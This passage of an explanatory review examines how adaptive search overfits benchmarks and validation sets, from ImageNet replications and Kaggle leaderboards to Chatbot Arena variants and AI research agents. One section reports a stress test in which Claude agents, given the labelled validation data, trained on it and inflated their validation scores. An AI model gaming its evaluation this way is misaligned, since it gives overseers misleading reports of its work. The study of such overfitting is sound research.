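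The formula describes the true gain but doesn't determine a search's gap. In the proof that a search can approach the limits, the proxy's score for an answer is the answer's expected true reward given all the comparisons. Selecting by this score produces no gap on average because the score already accounts for luck, much like the corrected scores that Smith and Winkler recommend. With this ideal proxy, true reward would level off once the search had used all the information, and would never fall. The decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from the ways a trained reward model falls short of the ideal.

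The experiment also provides little evidence about directed search, because it didn't train a model against the proxy. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tried exponential tilting, which gives more weight to answers with higher proxy scores and approximates the result of ideal reinforcement learning. The formula fit the results of both methods about equally well, but both only reweighted the same 8,192 random answers. Training could produce answers that random sampling would almost never find, including some whose proxy scores are badly wrong.

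### What a gradient adds

All the searches so far used only the evaluator's scores. A searcher who has the evaluator's weights can also compute its gradient, which can make the difference between random and directed search very large.

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise. The smallest change that turns "dog" into "cat" alters each pixel in proportion to its weight. If the distance to the boundary in this direction is D, the distance in any other direction is D divided by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one, with a cosine of typically about 1/√d, so a searcher moving in a random direction has to go about √d times as far. Fawzi and colleagues proved this in 2016 and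 extended it to some classifiers with curved boundaries.

For an image with 10,000 pixel values, √d is 100. The table compares four ways of choosing a direction:

| Method | Distance needed, as a multiple of D |
|---|---|
| One random direction | about 100 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | about 30 |
| 1,000 random directions, combined according to their scores | about 3 |
| Gradient | 1 |

The second and third methods use the same 1,000 evaluations. The second is random search, and the third adds up all the directions, each weighted by how much a small step along it raised the classifier's total. This makes the third method similar to the majority vote of coin flips. The third method does about ten times better than random search because it uses the information in every score instead of only the highest. With 10,001 evaluations, one for the original image and one for each pixel value,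 a searcher could calculate the gradient of a linear classifier exactly without knowing its weights.

The change that the gradient finds may be too small for a person to notice. The picture would still show a dog, so it would be no better as a picture of a cat, but its score would have crossed the threshold. A random change large enough to do the same would probably be visible as static. A search that follows gradients can therefore reach errors in the evaluator that a random search would miss even with an enormous budget.

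Following the gradient on a holdout means training on the test examples. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, this inflated scores at least ten times as much as random search did. Bayesian optimisation's extra 0.2 to 0.4 points put it much closer to random search than to training on the test set. It is directed, but it adjusts only a handful of settings, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network.

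### Evolutionary search for programs

Language models now direct another kind of search. An evolutionary coding agent keeps an archive of programs, uses a language model to modify or combine some of them, scores the results, and uses the scores to choose which programs to build on next. The agent has no gradient, but it can rewrite any line of a program, and the language model can use the task description and the error messages.

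*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collects 121 runs of these agents, each with 100 rounds of search, across four systems and 16 tasks. Ten tasks come from ALE-bench, a collection of programming contests in which better solutions score higher and no perfect solution is expected. The agents saw only their scores on public test cases. Afterwards, the researchers took each program that had held the lead during a run and scored it on the private test cases that the contest organisers use for judging.

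Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were checked on. On one contest problem, a system called OpenEvolve improved its private result by 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 points on the private tests. The check covered only 30 run-problem pairs. If these were spread evenly over the systems, 30% would be two or three problems, which is too few to rank the systems or link overfitting to a particular search strategy.

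The check also has no random baseline. Testing whether evolution overfits more than random search would require drawing 100 programs independently from the same language model, picking the best by public score and comparing its private score with the evolved program's. Pelleriti and colleagues note that evolutionary agents sometimes clearly outperform independent sampling, but that the advantage depends heavily on the task, the starting program, the evaluator and the model. They also cite Gideoni and colleagues' finding that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems.

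Comparisons of this kind show which method overfits more only if both winners are also scored on fresh test cases. On many popular tasks, that isn't possible. For example, one of the mathematical tasks in the collection is to pack circles into a given shape as tightly as possible. A program can calculate the quality of a packing exactly, so there is no sampling error and no gap. If evolution beats independent sampling on such a task, it has searched better, but the result isn't evidence about overfitting. The six research agents in *FML-bench* differed mainly in how they searched, but three runs per task are probably too few to separate their gaps from chance.

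The run records suggest that evolutionary search is less directed in practice than its design implies. On the contest problems, the winning program was typically only four edits away from the starting program, and most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to the winner. The typical run found its winner about halfway through, and its gap could not grow after that because the leader did not change. Across all tasks, about 30% of the lines the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. An agent that keeps restoring old code is partly scoring the same candidates again, so a count of 100 evaluations overstates how many different chances it had to score well by luck.

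## How much have human researchers overfitted the test sets they share?

A research community can run an adaptive search without planning to. Researchers read each other's scores, copy the best designs, change them and score the results on the same test set. Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that tens of thousands of papers have used the 2012 version of ImageNet. Most of them use the same 50,000 photographs both to develop their models and to report results.

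For a model with 75% accuracy, sampling error on that many photographs has a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Even the best of a million equally good, independent models would have a gap of about 0.9 points. The attack by Feldman and colleagues gained 3 points in 5,200 queries because it deliberately exploited the test set. So if the community behaves like a random search, its overfitting will be almost too small to measure. A gap of several points would suggest that researchers have learned a lot about the test set's errors.

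### New photographs for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues looked for such a gap by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. CIFAR-10's creators took the pictures from a larger collection, Tiny Images, and paid students to label them. Recht and colleagues used the same collection, and two of them did the students' job. They also matched the mix of keywords. According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), for instance, pictures with the keyword "arabian" make up 1.14% of the new set and 1.12% of the original. Fregonara and colleagues later used the new set, CIFAR-10.1, to check their own results.

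For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a named object. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency. The researchers picked 10,000 new photographs whose selection frequencies resembled those of the original test set.

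Every model did worse on the new pictures:

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy, % | New accuracy, % | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (old method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (old method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
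| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The pattern of these drops across models doesn't fit severe overfitting. If reusing the test sets had caused the drops, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy on new images. Instead, they lost the least on CIFAR-10 and about as much as the others on ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the original test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set.

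A harder test spreads out the scores of strong models, so a slope above one doesn't mean that later models overfitted less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and bell curves describe the variation. In that model, a harder test moves all classifiers the same distance along the curve. The published CIFAR-10 accuracies fit this well, with a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations for both the random-features method and the best network. On ImageNet, the shift is about 0.32 for the two oldest models in the table and 0.35 for recent ones. That difference equals about one point of accuracy, which is roughly the sampling error of the new test set. The experiment therefore rules out a large build-up of overfitting on ImageNet, but not the 0.9 points that the best of a million models might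 gain by luck.

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures are slightly harder. To see how much the choice of photographs matters, they assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool, with all labels checked by hand. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the matched set, 3 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2 points higher on the most frequently selected ones. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range in accuracy among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

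But this explanation is incomplete. The matched photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals, so by this measure they should have been slightly easier. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people annotated the pictures. Neither retuning the models nor training them on part of the new data explained the drop.

They also acknowledge that any amount of tuning on a test set might make every model lose about the same number of points, which would leave their ranking unchanged. But Arora and Zhang note that models from before the ImageNet test set existed show a similar drop, even though nobody could have tuned them on it. Reuse is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

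### 120 competitions with a hidden second test

Kaggle competitions avoid the need to recreate an old test set, because the organisers usually split one pool of test examples at random between the public ranking and the final, private one. Entrants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which are which. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

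They examined the 34 competitions scored by accuracy most closely. In all but one, public and private scores were nearly equal across the whole range of submissions. In two of the four largest competitions, the scores differed by about one point among the top 10% of submissions. In one, a speech recognition contest, the public scores were lower than the private scores, which is the opposite of overfitting. The public scores were higher in the other, where entrants predicted which insurance policy a customer would buy.

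The insurance contest had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples, and accuracy was about 55%. Choosing the best of that many equally good, independent submissions would produce a gap of 0.8 points. If a single entrant had made them all on a two-class test of the same size, a majority vote could have produced a gap of about 20 points. The observed gap is much closer to what random search would produce than to what a successful attack would.

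Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of the test examples would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. In most of the four contests, large differences were more common than this calculation predicts. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as we would expect from mild overfitting. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many came from the same software, so their chance differences were probably correlated. And with 200,000 test examples, even a negligible difference can be statistically significant.

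The exceptions had small test sets or a flawed division into public and private parts, as Roelofs and colleagues found from the data descriptions and Kaggle's forums:

| Competition | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the Human Brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Data from only seven people, not randomly divided |
| Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Division not random |
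| Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Text – Non Text Classification | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

On 90 examples, a model with 80% accuracy has a sampling error of 4.2 points. The last competition in the table received 1,185 submissions, and the best of that many equally good, independent models would score about 14 points above its true accuracy, even without any adaptation to the test set. The brain-recording contest shows that the number of examples can be misleading. A model can happen to suit the brains of a few particular people, and thousands more recordings from those people wouldn't reveal it.

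Kaggle also gives entrants a reason not to overfit, because only the private score determines the winners. Some entrants overfit anyway. In a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from the private ones. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes other possible motives, such as discouraging rivals with an impossibly high score or recovering hidden answers to use as training data.

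### Why ordinary researchers overfit so little

Several explanations from earlier sections apply here: models make similar mistakes, tests with many classes are harder to exploit, and researchers who notice only clear improvements behave much like the Ladder. Two more concern the researcher's memory and the simplicity of successful models.

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, look for assumptions about analysts that lie between a fixed list of queries and the worst case. In their model, an analyst's knowledge is a set of numbers, h. After each answer a, the analyst updates it by some rule,

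new h = ψ(old h, a),

and then chooses the next query using only h. If h never changes, the queries are fixed in advance. If h stores every answer exactly, the analyst can carry out any attack.

A *progressive* analyst gives more weight to recent results. Suppose two such analysts start with different knowledge and then see the same answer. The update must shrink the difference between them to at most a fraction λ of its former size, so the influence of old answers fades. For t queries on n examples, with one score per query, the worst-case error is of order

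√(K log t / n), where K = log(1/(1−λ)) / log(1/λ).

Forgetting therefore multiplies the error for a fixed list of queries by √K, instead of letting it grow with √t. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| λ | Queries until an answer's influence halves | K | Error relative to a fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 | 21 |

An analyst with perfect memory can produce about 12 times the error of a list of queries fixed in advance after 1,000 queries, and about 270 times after a million. Imperfect memory with λ = 0.99 therefore gives no useful protection in a short search but a great deal in a very long one.

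The proof replaces the analyst with one who has seen only the last few answers. Older answers have little effect on what the real analyst knows, so the two analysts' knowledge is nearly the same, and identical once rounded to a limited number of digits. The real analyst therefore can't overfit much more than one who adapts to only a few answers. Rounding is a reasonable assumption, since people rarely use more than the first few digits of a score.

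A *conservative* analyst has the opposite bias and anchors on early results. Each new answer can change this analyst's knowledge by at most η times as much as the previous answer could. The error is of order (K log t)^(1/4)/√n, with K = 1/log(1/η). For any fixed η below 1, the error again grows very slowly with the number of queries.

Both guarantees assume that an algorithm controls the answers, for example by adding noise, whereas most benchmarks return exact scores. Arora and Zhang also object that nobody can test whether researchers forget in this way. The model is also harder to apply to a whole field, because published code preserves the choices that an old result led to, even if the researcher forgets the result. ResNet, for example, inherited training and testing procedures from AlexNet. A field could therefore forget much more slowly than its members do. Zrnic and Hardt show that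 their definitions of fading memory also cover some standard algorithms, including gradient descent in certain settings.

Arora and Zhang's own explanation depends on how many bits it takes to describe the finished model, not on how researchers found it. The description is for an imaginary expert who knew everything about the field when the test set was created, then slept for years like Rip van Winkle. It must let this expert train a model that performs as well as the published one. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for a technique that existed before the test set. A later technique such as batch normalisation needs a full explanation, since researchers may have adopted it because it did well on this test set.

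The expert knows nothing about the test set, so the reasoning behind Dwork and colleagues' description-length bound also applies here, with the bits that describe the final model replacing the bits in the feedback.

Arora and Zhang worked this out for ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers. On ImageNet, its top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label isn't among its five best guesses, is 4.49%. They wrote out its design and training method in English, equations and diagrams, counted one bit per English character, and arrived at 426 bits. With 50,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the true error p then satisfies

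p ≤ 0.0449 + √(2 ln 2 × p(1−p) × (426 + 17) / 50,000),

where the extra 17 bits allow for the confidence level and for not knowing the description's length in advance. The largest p that satisfies this is 7.39%, so the model's true accuracy is at most 2.9 points below its score.

In the ImageNet replication, average top-5 accuracy fell by 8.2 points on the matched photographs. If the estimate for ResNet-152 is typical, reuse of the test set can explain less than half of that drop.

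The weakest step is counting the bits. The figure of 426 assumes that AlexNet's design didn't depend on the 2012 test set. Arora and Zhang argue that it didn't because AlexNet's developers worked with the 2010 data. Without that assumption, the description takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%. Counting ten bits per English word raises it to 9.49%. The method must also work for most random starting points of the network, so the estimate doesn't cover a model chosen for its lucky random seed.

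### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where members of the public evaluate models. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of decided votes. Companies have a strong motive to reach the top because journalists and the AI industry follow the rankings closely.

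*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published the score of only one. It identified 27 private variants from Meta before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the Llama 4 model that did so well on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

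To show how much luck can affect a score, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in a 2025 statement that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting many models and keeping the best score. The intervals of about 21 points either way imply a standard deviation of roughly 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

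The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing but describe the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain would be real improvement. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

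The formula for equally good candidates gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the noise is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. So a gap of 10 to 20 points is plausible, but a gap of 100 isn't. Even a gap of that smaller size can affect rankings, since two copies of the same model scored 17 points apart and ranked four places apart.

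Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is a real gain. In another test by Singh and colleagues, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some difference in quality as well as luck.

Unlike ImageNet, Chatbot Arena keeps collecting new data, so the gap shrinks after a model's release. If 3,000 votes influenced the choice of variant and stay in the average, 3,000 fresh votes halve the gap. Arena announced that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. But fresh votes can't correct systematic error, such as voters' shared preference for a certain style regardless of accuracy.

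### Specification searches in science

Scientists also search for good results on fixed data. An economist might estimate the effect of a training programme on wages, then try other control variables, age groups or ways of handling missing data. Each version is a *specification*, and trying many and reporting the most impressive is a specification search. Bertran and colleagues compare benchmark overfitting to this practice, which critics call data dredging or p-hacking.

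Suppose the programme has no effect, and each specification has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result anyway. With 20 independent specifications, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Real specifications use mostly the same data, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance falls to about 22%, which is still more than four times the chance with a single specification. These figures don't measure how often scientists search this way.

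A scientist can be misled without searching for a particular answer. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* relates leaderboards to Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst removes the weakest variables from a statistical model and then tests the rest as if they had been the only ones. Suppose an analyst separately tests 50 variables that have nothing to do with the outcome and keeps those with a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance) below 0.25. About 12 will remain, and two or three of them will look significant at the 5% level. If the analyst had picked 12 in advance, fewer than one would look significant on average.

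Sample size explains much of the difference from ImageNet. In an experiment with 100 people in each of two groups, the sampling error in the estimated effect is about 0.14 standard deviations of the outcome. If there were no real effect, the best of 20 independent specifications would still show one of about 0.26 standard deviations, which is as large as many real effects. On ImageNet, sampling error is 0.19 points, while the models' accuracies range over tens of points. Many studies also have no equivalent of Kaggle's private test set, so researchers report an effect estimated from the same data they used to choose the specification.

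### The attempts that nobody publishes

Researchers usually publish the candidates that survived a search but not how many they tried. Arora and Zhang write that teams use automated search to try huge numbers of models and publish only the best. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known projects whose developers tuned their models on the same data they used to report results. For example, the developers of the language model BERT chose the settings that did best on the development set of a language benchmark and, for tasks with small datasets, also picked the best of several random restarts.

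Unless we know how many models researchers tried, we can infer little about how they searched, even from a precisely measured gap. On ImageNet, the best of 30 equally good, independent models would have a gap of about 0.4 points. A much larger search among near-copies would produce about the same gap, if researchers picked the best of 100,000 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Testing only published models could make studies with new test sets overestimate or underestimate overfitting. The models developers choose to publish should have more inflated scores than the ones they discard, so finding little inflation among published models is reassuring. But Recht and colleagues could test only models with available code, and people may be more likely to maintain and share code for models that also work on their own problems. That would leave out some of the worst cases of overfitting.

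Kaggle's records are more complete because they cover every submission to the public test set, including the failures. They omit experiments that entrants ran on their own computers, but those never used the public test answers. Most published research has no such record, though an AI research agent's log can contain every candidate and every score.

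## How much do AI research agents overfit the data they are scored on?

An AI research agent leaves a log of every candidate and can also be reset. A person who has seen which ideas scored well can't forget them, but a fresh copy of an agent has only its training and its prompt. Bertran and colleagues use this to test how much an agent's final model depends on what the agent learned from its validation scores. In their experiments, a fresh agent takes the place of the expert Arora and Zhang had to imagine, who slept through years of benchmark results.

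### Strategies in 32 tokens

Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, fills all three roles in the experiment. Like the photograph agent, an *explorer* uses validation scores to guide its search, which runs for up to several hundred rounds. Each new best score marks a checkpoint. For every checkpoint, a *compressor* reads the explorer's log and best script and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A *reproducer* then writes its own script from only this description and the training data, with instructions not to do any tuning. So anything the explorer learned from the validation set can reach the reproducer's model only through the description.

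The descriptions are terse. One for CIFAR-10 lists the layer widths of a small network, the optimiser's settings and the batch size. For a language model, the compressor used what looks like its own shorthand, beginning "12L 768", which means 12 layers of width 768. Such notes are enough for the reproducer because its prior knowledge covers how people usually train models, so the notes only have to specify which of the usual choices to make.

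| Task | Validation examples | Checkpoints reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Generating small images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Predicting which of two answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
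| Modelling Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

In all, the reproducers succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, with either length of description. The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on a test set of the same size that no agent saw. Bertran and colleagues gradually shortened the description of one language model that had about 30 unusual design choices. Performance held up with descriptions as short as 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the description no longer included the batch size and two other settings.

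A reproduction counts as a success if the explorer's validation result is at most 5% better than the reproduction's in relative terms, which is a loose standard. Reproducers with a blank description reached 79.2% accuracy on the income task and 91.1% on the sentence task from general knowledge alone. The explorers' final accuracies were about 82% and 94%, less than 5% better, so a blank description would probably have passed at all eight checkpoints on those two tasks. Gene expression is a more demanding test, since reproducers with a blank description reached 61.8% and the explorer reached about 75%.

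The standard is also too loose to detect scores inflated by chance. On CIFAR-10, a model at 94% could lose about 4.5 points and still pass, but the best of 300 equally good, independent models would score only about one point too high on 5,000 photographs. The reproductions therefore rule out heavy memorisation of the validation set, but the close match between validation and test scores is better evidence against smaller gaps.

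Description length also gives a formal guarantee, by an argument that Dwork and colleagues introduced. A 32-token description from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries about 530 bits, not far from the 426 that Arora and Zhang needed for ResNet-152. With 95% confidence, the reproducer's true accuracy is then within about 20 points of its validation score on 5,000 examples, or within 6 points on 50,000. These limits are wide because the calculation treats every 32-token string, including nonsense, as equally likely. Weighting each description by its probability under a language model could tighten them, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to choose suitable probabilities. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model. A close match suggests that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it doesn't limit the explorer's own gap.

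### One bit per attempt

In a second experiment, the evaluator returns only whether each new model beat the best one so far, which makes it the Ladder without the scores. On all eight tasks, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well on test data as explorers with exact scores, or slightly better, so the exact scores apparently helped little. Bertran and colleagues suggest that an agent often chooses between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

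This feedback directly limits the explorer's own gap, by the same description-length argument. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each possible record of answers leads to a single model.

It remains to count the records. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 attempts and stopped a search after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the j-th improvement, the record contains only the positions of the other j − 1 improvements among the 49 later attempts. For j = 7 there are about 14 million possibilities, or 24 bits. If N is the number of possible records and n the number of validation examples, then with 95% probability every checkpoint's true accuracy is within

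√(ln(2N × 7/0.05) / (2n))

of its validation score. The factor 7/0.05 divides a 5% risk of error equally among the seven checkpoints. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 points at the first checkpoint and 4.7 at the seventh.

The number of attempts has little effect on this margin, because the record grows by several bits with each improvement but hardly at all with a failed attempt. Allowing 500 attempts instead of 50, but still only seven improvements, would widen the margin from 4.7 points to 6.0. The guarantee holds only if the researcher sets the limits on attempts and improvements before seeing the record.

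The formula assumes the largest possible noise, which occurs at 50% accuracy. Scores near 94% vary less, and accounting for this shrinks the margins by almost half in the best cases. The table gives the reduced margins for the final checkpoints on the five classification tasks. The last column is s × m(50), the expected gap if the search had kept the best of 50 equally good, independent models.

| Task | Final accuracy, % | Margin at 95% confidence, in points | Gap from luck alone, in points |
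|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Gene expression | 74.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Sentences | 94.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | 66.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Validation and test accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margins in all five cases. A gap of 1.9 points is larger than chance differences among equally good candidates would usually produce, even on CIFAR-10, where sampling error in the test set adds about 0.3 points either way. Some search may have adapted slightly to its validation set, though one difference out of five is weak evidence.

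The margins also make it possible to confirm progress without a test set. Explorers on the income task started near 78% accuracy and finished near 82%. That rise is larger than the starting and final margins combined, so it can't be due only to chance in the choice of validation examples.

Both experiments assume that the agent knows nothing about the validation examples in advance. Most of the datasets are old and public, so Claude may have seen them during its own training. Bertran and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that explorers improve over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and that reproducers do worse when their descriptions are too short. But the small gaps between validation and test scores don't help settle the question, because for six of the tasks the two sets are random halves of one pool, and remembered answers would raise both scores by similar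 amounts. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments on data collected after the model's training ended.

### Agents with access to the answers

The explorers in these experiments had a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches and choose between them by the metric. For a stress test, Bertran and colleagues told them that their only objective was to maximise validation accuracy and that past agents had done very well on the same task. They also put the labelled validation examples in the explorers' workspace. In the stress test, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result in relative terms (such as 90% against 81%) at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

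The explorers got these results by training on the validation examples. Some mixed them into the training data, others fine-tuned a finished model on them, and on two tasks the explorer switched to training only on them. Validation and test results typically rose together at first. Once the explorer began training on the validation examples, its validation results kept improving while its test results stalled or fell.

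Fresh reproducers did not gain the same advantage, even with descriptions of up to 128 tokens. A description may include training on the validation set, but the reproducer has no validation set to train on. The explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce identified overfitting with few false alarms.

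Someone without unseen test data could check for overfitting by having a fresh agent rebuild a model from a short description and comparing the two validation scores. This check is better at finding memorised answers than lucky choices. For instance, if a learning rate happens to suit the validation examples, the fresh agent will use the same rate and may get part of the same lucky score.

The stress test changed several conditions together:

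| Task | Validation examples, main experiment | Validation examples, stress test | Label noise in the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 5,000 | none added |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Sentences | 20,000 | 5,000 | none added |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 500, from 100 classes | none added |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Images, preferences and Wikipedia text | unchanged | unchanged | none added |

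The smaller sets alone would have increased overfitting. On 200 photographs, a model with 90% accuracy has a sampling error of 2.1 points, so the best of 100 equally good, independent models would score about 5 points above its true accuracy. Even if no model were trained on the answers, that would be more than half the gap needed to count as overfitting here.

But the explorers also trained on the validation data in the three tasks in the last row, where only the instruction and the access had changed. So they did not need smaller sets or noisy labels to do this, though they did need access to the examples. We can't tell from these runs whether the demanding instruction mattered. An agent with the same access and a neutral instruction might have done the same, perhaps because more data usually helps.

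### Three days of search on Kaggle problems

Overfitting may take longer to appear than a few hundred short training runs allow. Toledo and colleagues (2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions, and performance could get worse as a search went on. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found no statistically significant advantage for more advanced search algorithms over greedy search, although noisy scores may have hidden one. It also reports that the agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if someone had picked their final submissions by test score instead of validation score.

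That second figure, 9 to 13 points, measures the points lost to imperfect selection, but it probably overstates what a better selection rule could recover. Picking by test score also favours submissions that were lucky on the test data, the same advantage that Fregonara and colleagues measured when they tuned on the test set. A rule that doesn't use the test scores could not recover the part of the gap that comes from this luck.

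Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the decline in long searches came from unreliable scoring. In the earlier systems, each agent divided the data into training and validation parts itself, wrote its own scoring code and reported the result. Their system, AIRA2, takes these jobs away from the agents. It divides the labelled data once:

- 80% is for training, and the agents can see all of it.
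- 10% is for scoring candidates during the search. The agents see the scores but not the labels.
- 10% is for choosing the final submission. Neither the agents nor the search uses it before then.

Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own GPU. An agent receives one or two earlier programs, usually high-scoring ones, and tries to improve or combine them. A separate process then scores the new program. The test covered 30 competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each.

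The researchers also ran a version in which agents scored themselves, and another in which every program started from scratch, with no memory of earlier attempts. The table gives the average percentile rank on each competition's real leaderboard, where 100 is first place. Each figure has a standard error of about four points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
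| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Every program starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Between 24 and 72 hours of search, performance kept rising with fixed, hidden scoring but did not improve with self-scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a difference between the two of 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, but elsewhere in the paper they give 13.0 and 18.4.

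Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether AIRA2 had overfitted the 10% of the data that guided its search. If it had, picking the final program by its score on that data should have given worse test results than picking it by its score on data the search had not used, and test results should have declined over time. Test results differed only marginally between the two methods and kept improving with both. Picking by test score would have added about four percentile points, though some of that gain would again be luck. The researchers conclude that noise in the scoring caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised their data. They add that true overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

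Private splits, which score each candidate on its own random split, can do harm because they remove most of the luck that candidates share on a fixed split. If errors on the fixed split had a correlation of 0.6, as among ImageNet classifiers, giving several equally good candidates private splits of the same size would increase the expected gap between the top score and that candidate's true performance by more than half. A poor program could then beat a good one by getting an easier split. Agents that average over several splits would be harmed less.

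Private splits may not be the main cause, however, because the self-scoring version lacked three safeguards. Its agents could choose the split, see the labels and make mistakes in the scoring code. In some runs, a bug gave a program a perfect validation score regardless of the data, so the search could make no further progress. The comparison supports using the three safeguards together but doesn't show how much each contributes.

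The last row of the table provides the random baseline that was missing from the study of evolutionary coding agents by Pelleriti and colleagues. The baseline used the same hardware, hidden scoring and number of hours as the adaptive search. Adaptive search was ahead by 5 points after three hours and by 11 after 72, and the final difference is about twice its standard error. The real gains on test data outweighed any extra overfitting from building on high-scoring programs.

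### Smaller datasets

Kaggle competitions and image benchmarks usually supply thousands of validation examples, but many practical datasets are much smaller. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) studied tabular datasets, some with fewer than a thousand rows. On four datasets, they ran Karpathy's autoresearch loop for 50 rounds, starting from a simple neural network and keeping each change that raised the validation score.

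The loop cost $20 to $50 per dataset and finished 0.1% behind ordinary hyperparameter tuning with 50 trials. That difference is too small, and covers too few datasets, to attribute to overfitting. Sergazinov and colleagues blame the search, because the agent kept to a narrow set of techniques, tested one change at a time and was poor at setting numbers such as the learning rate.

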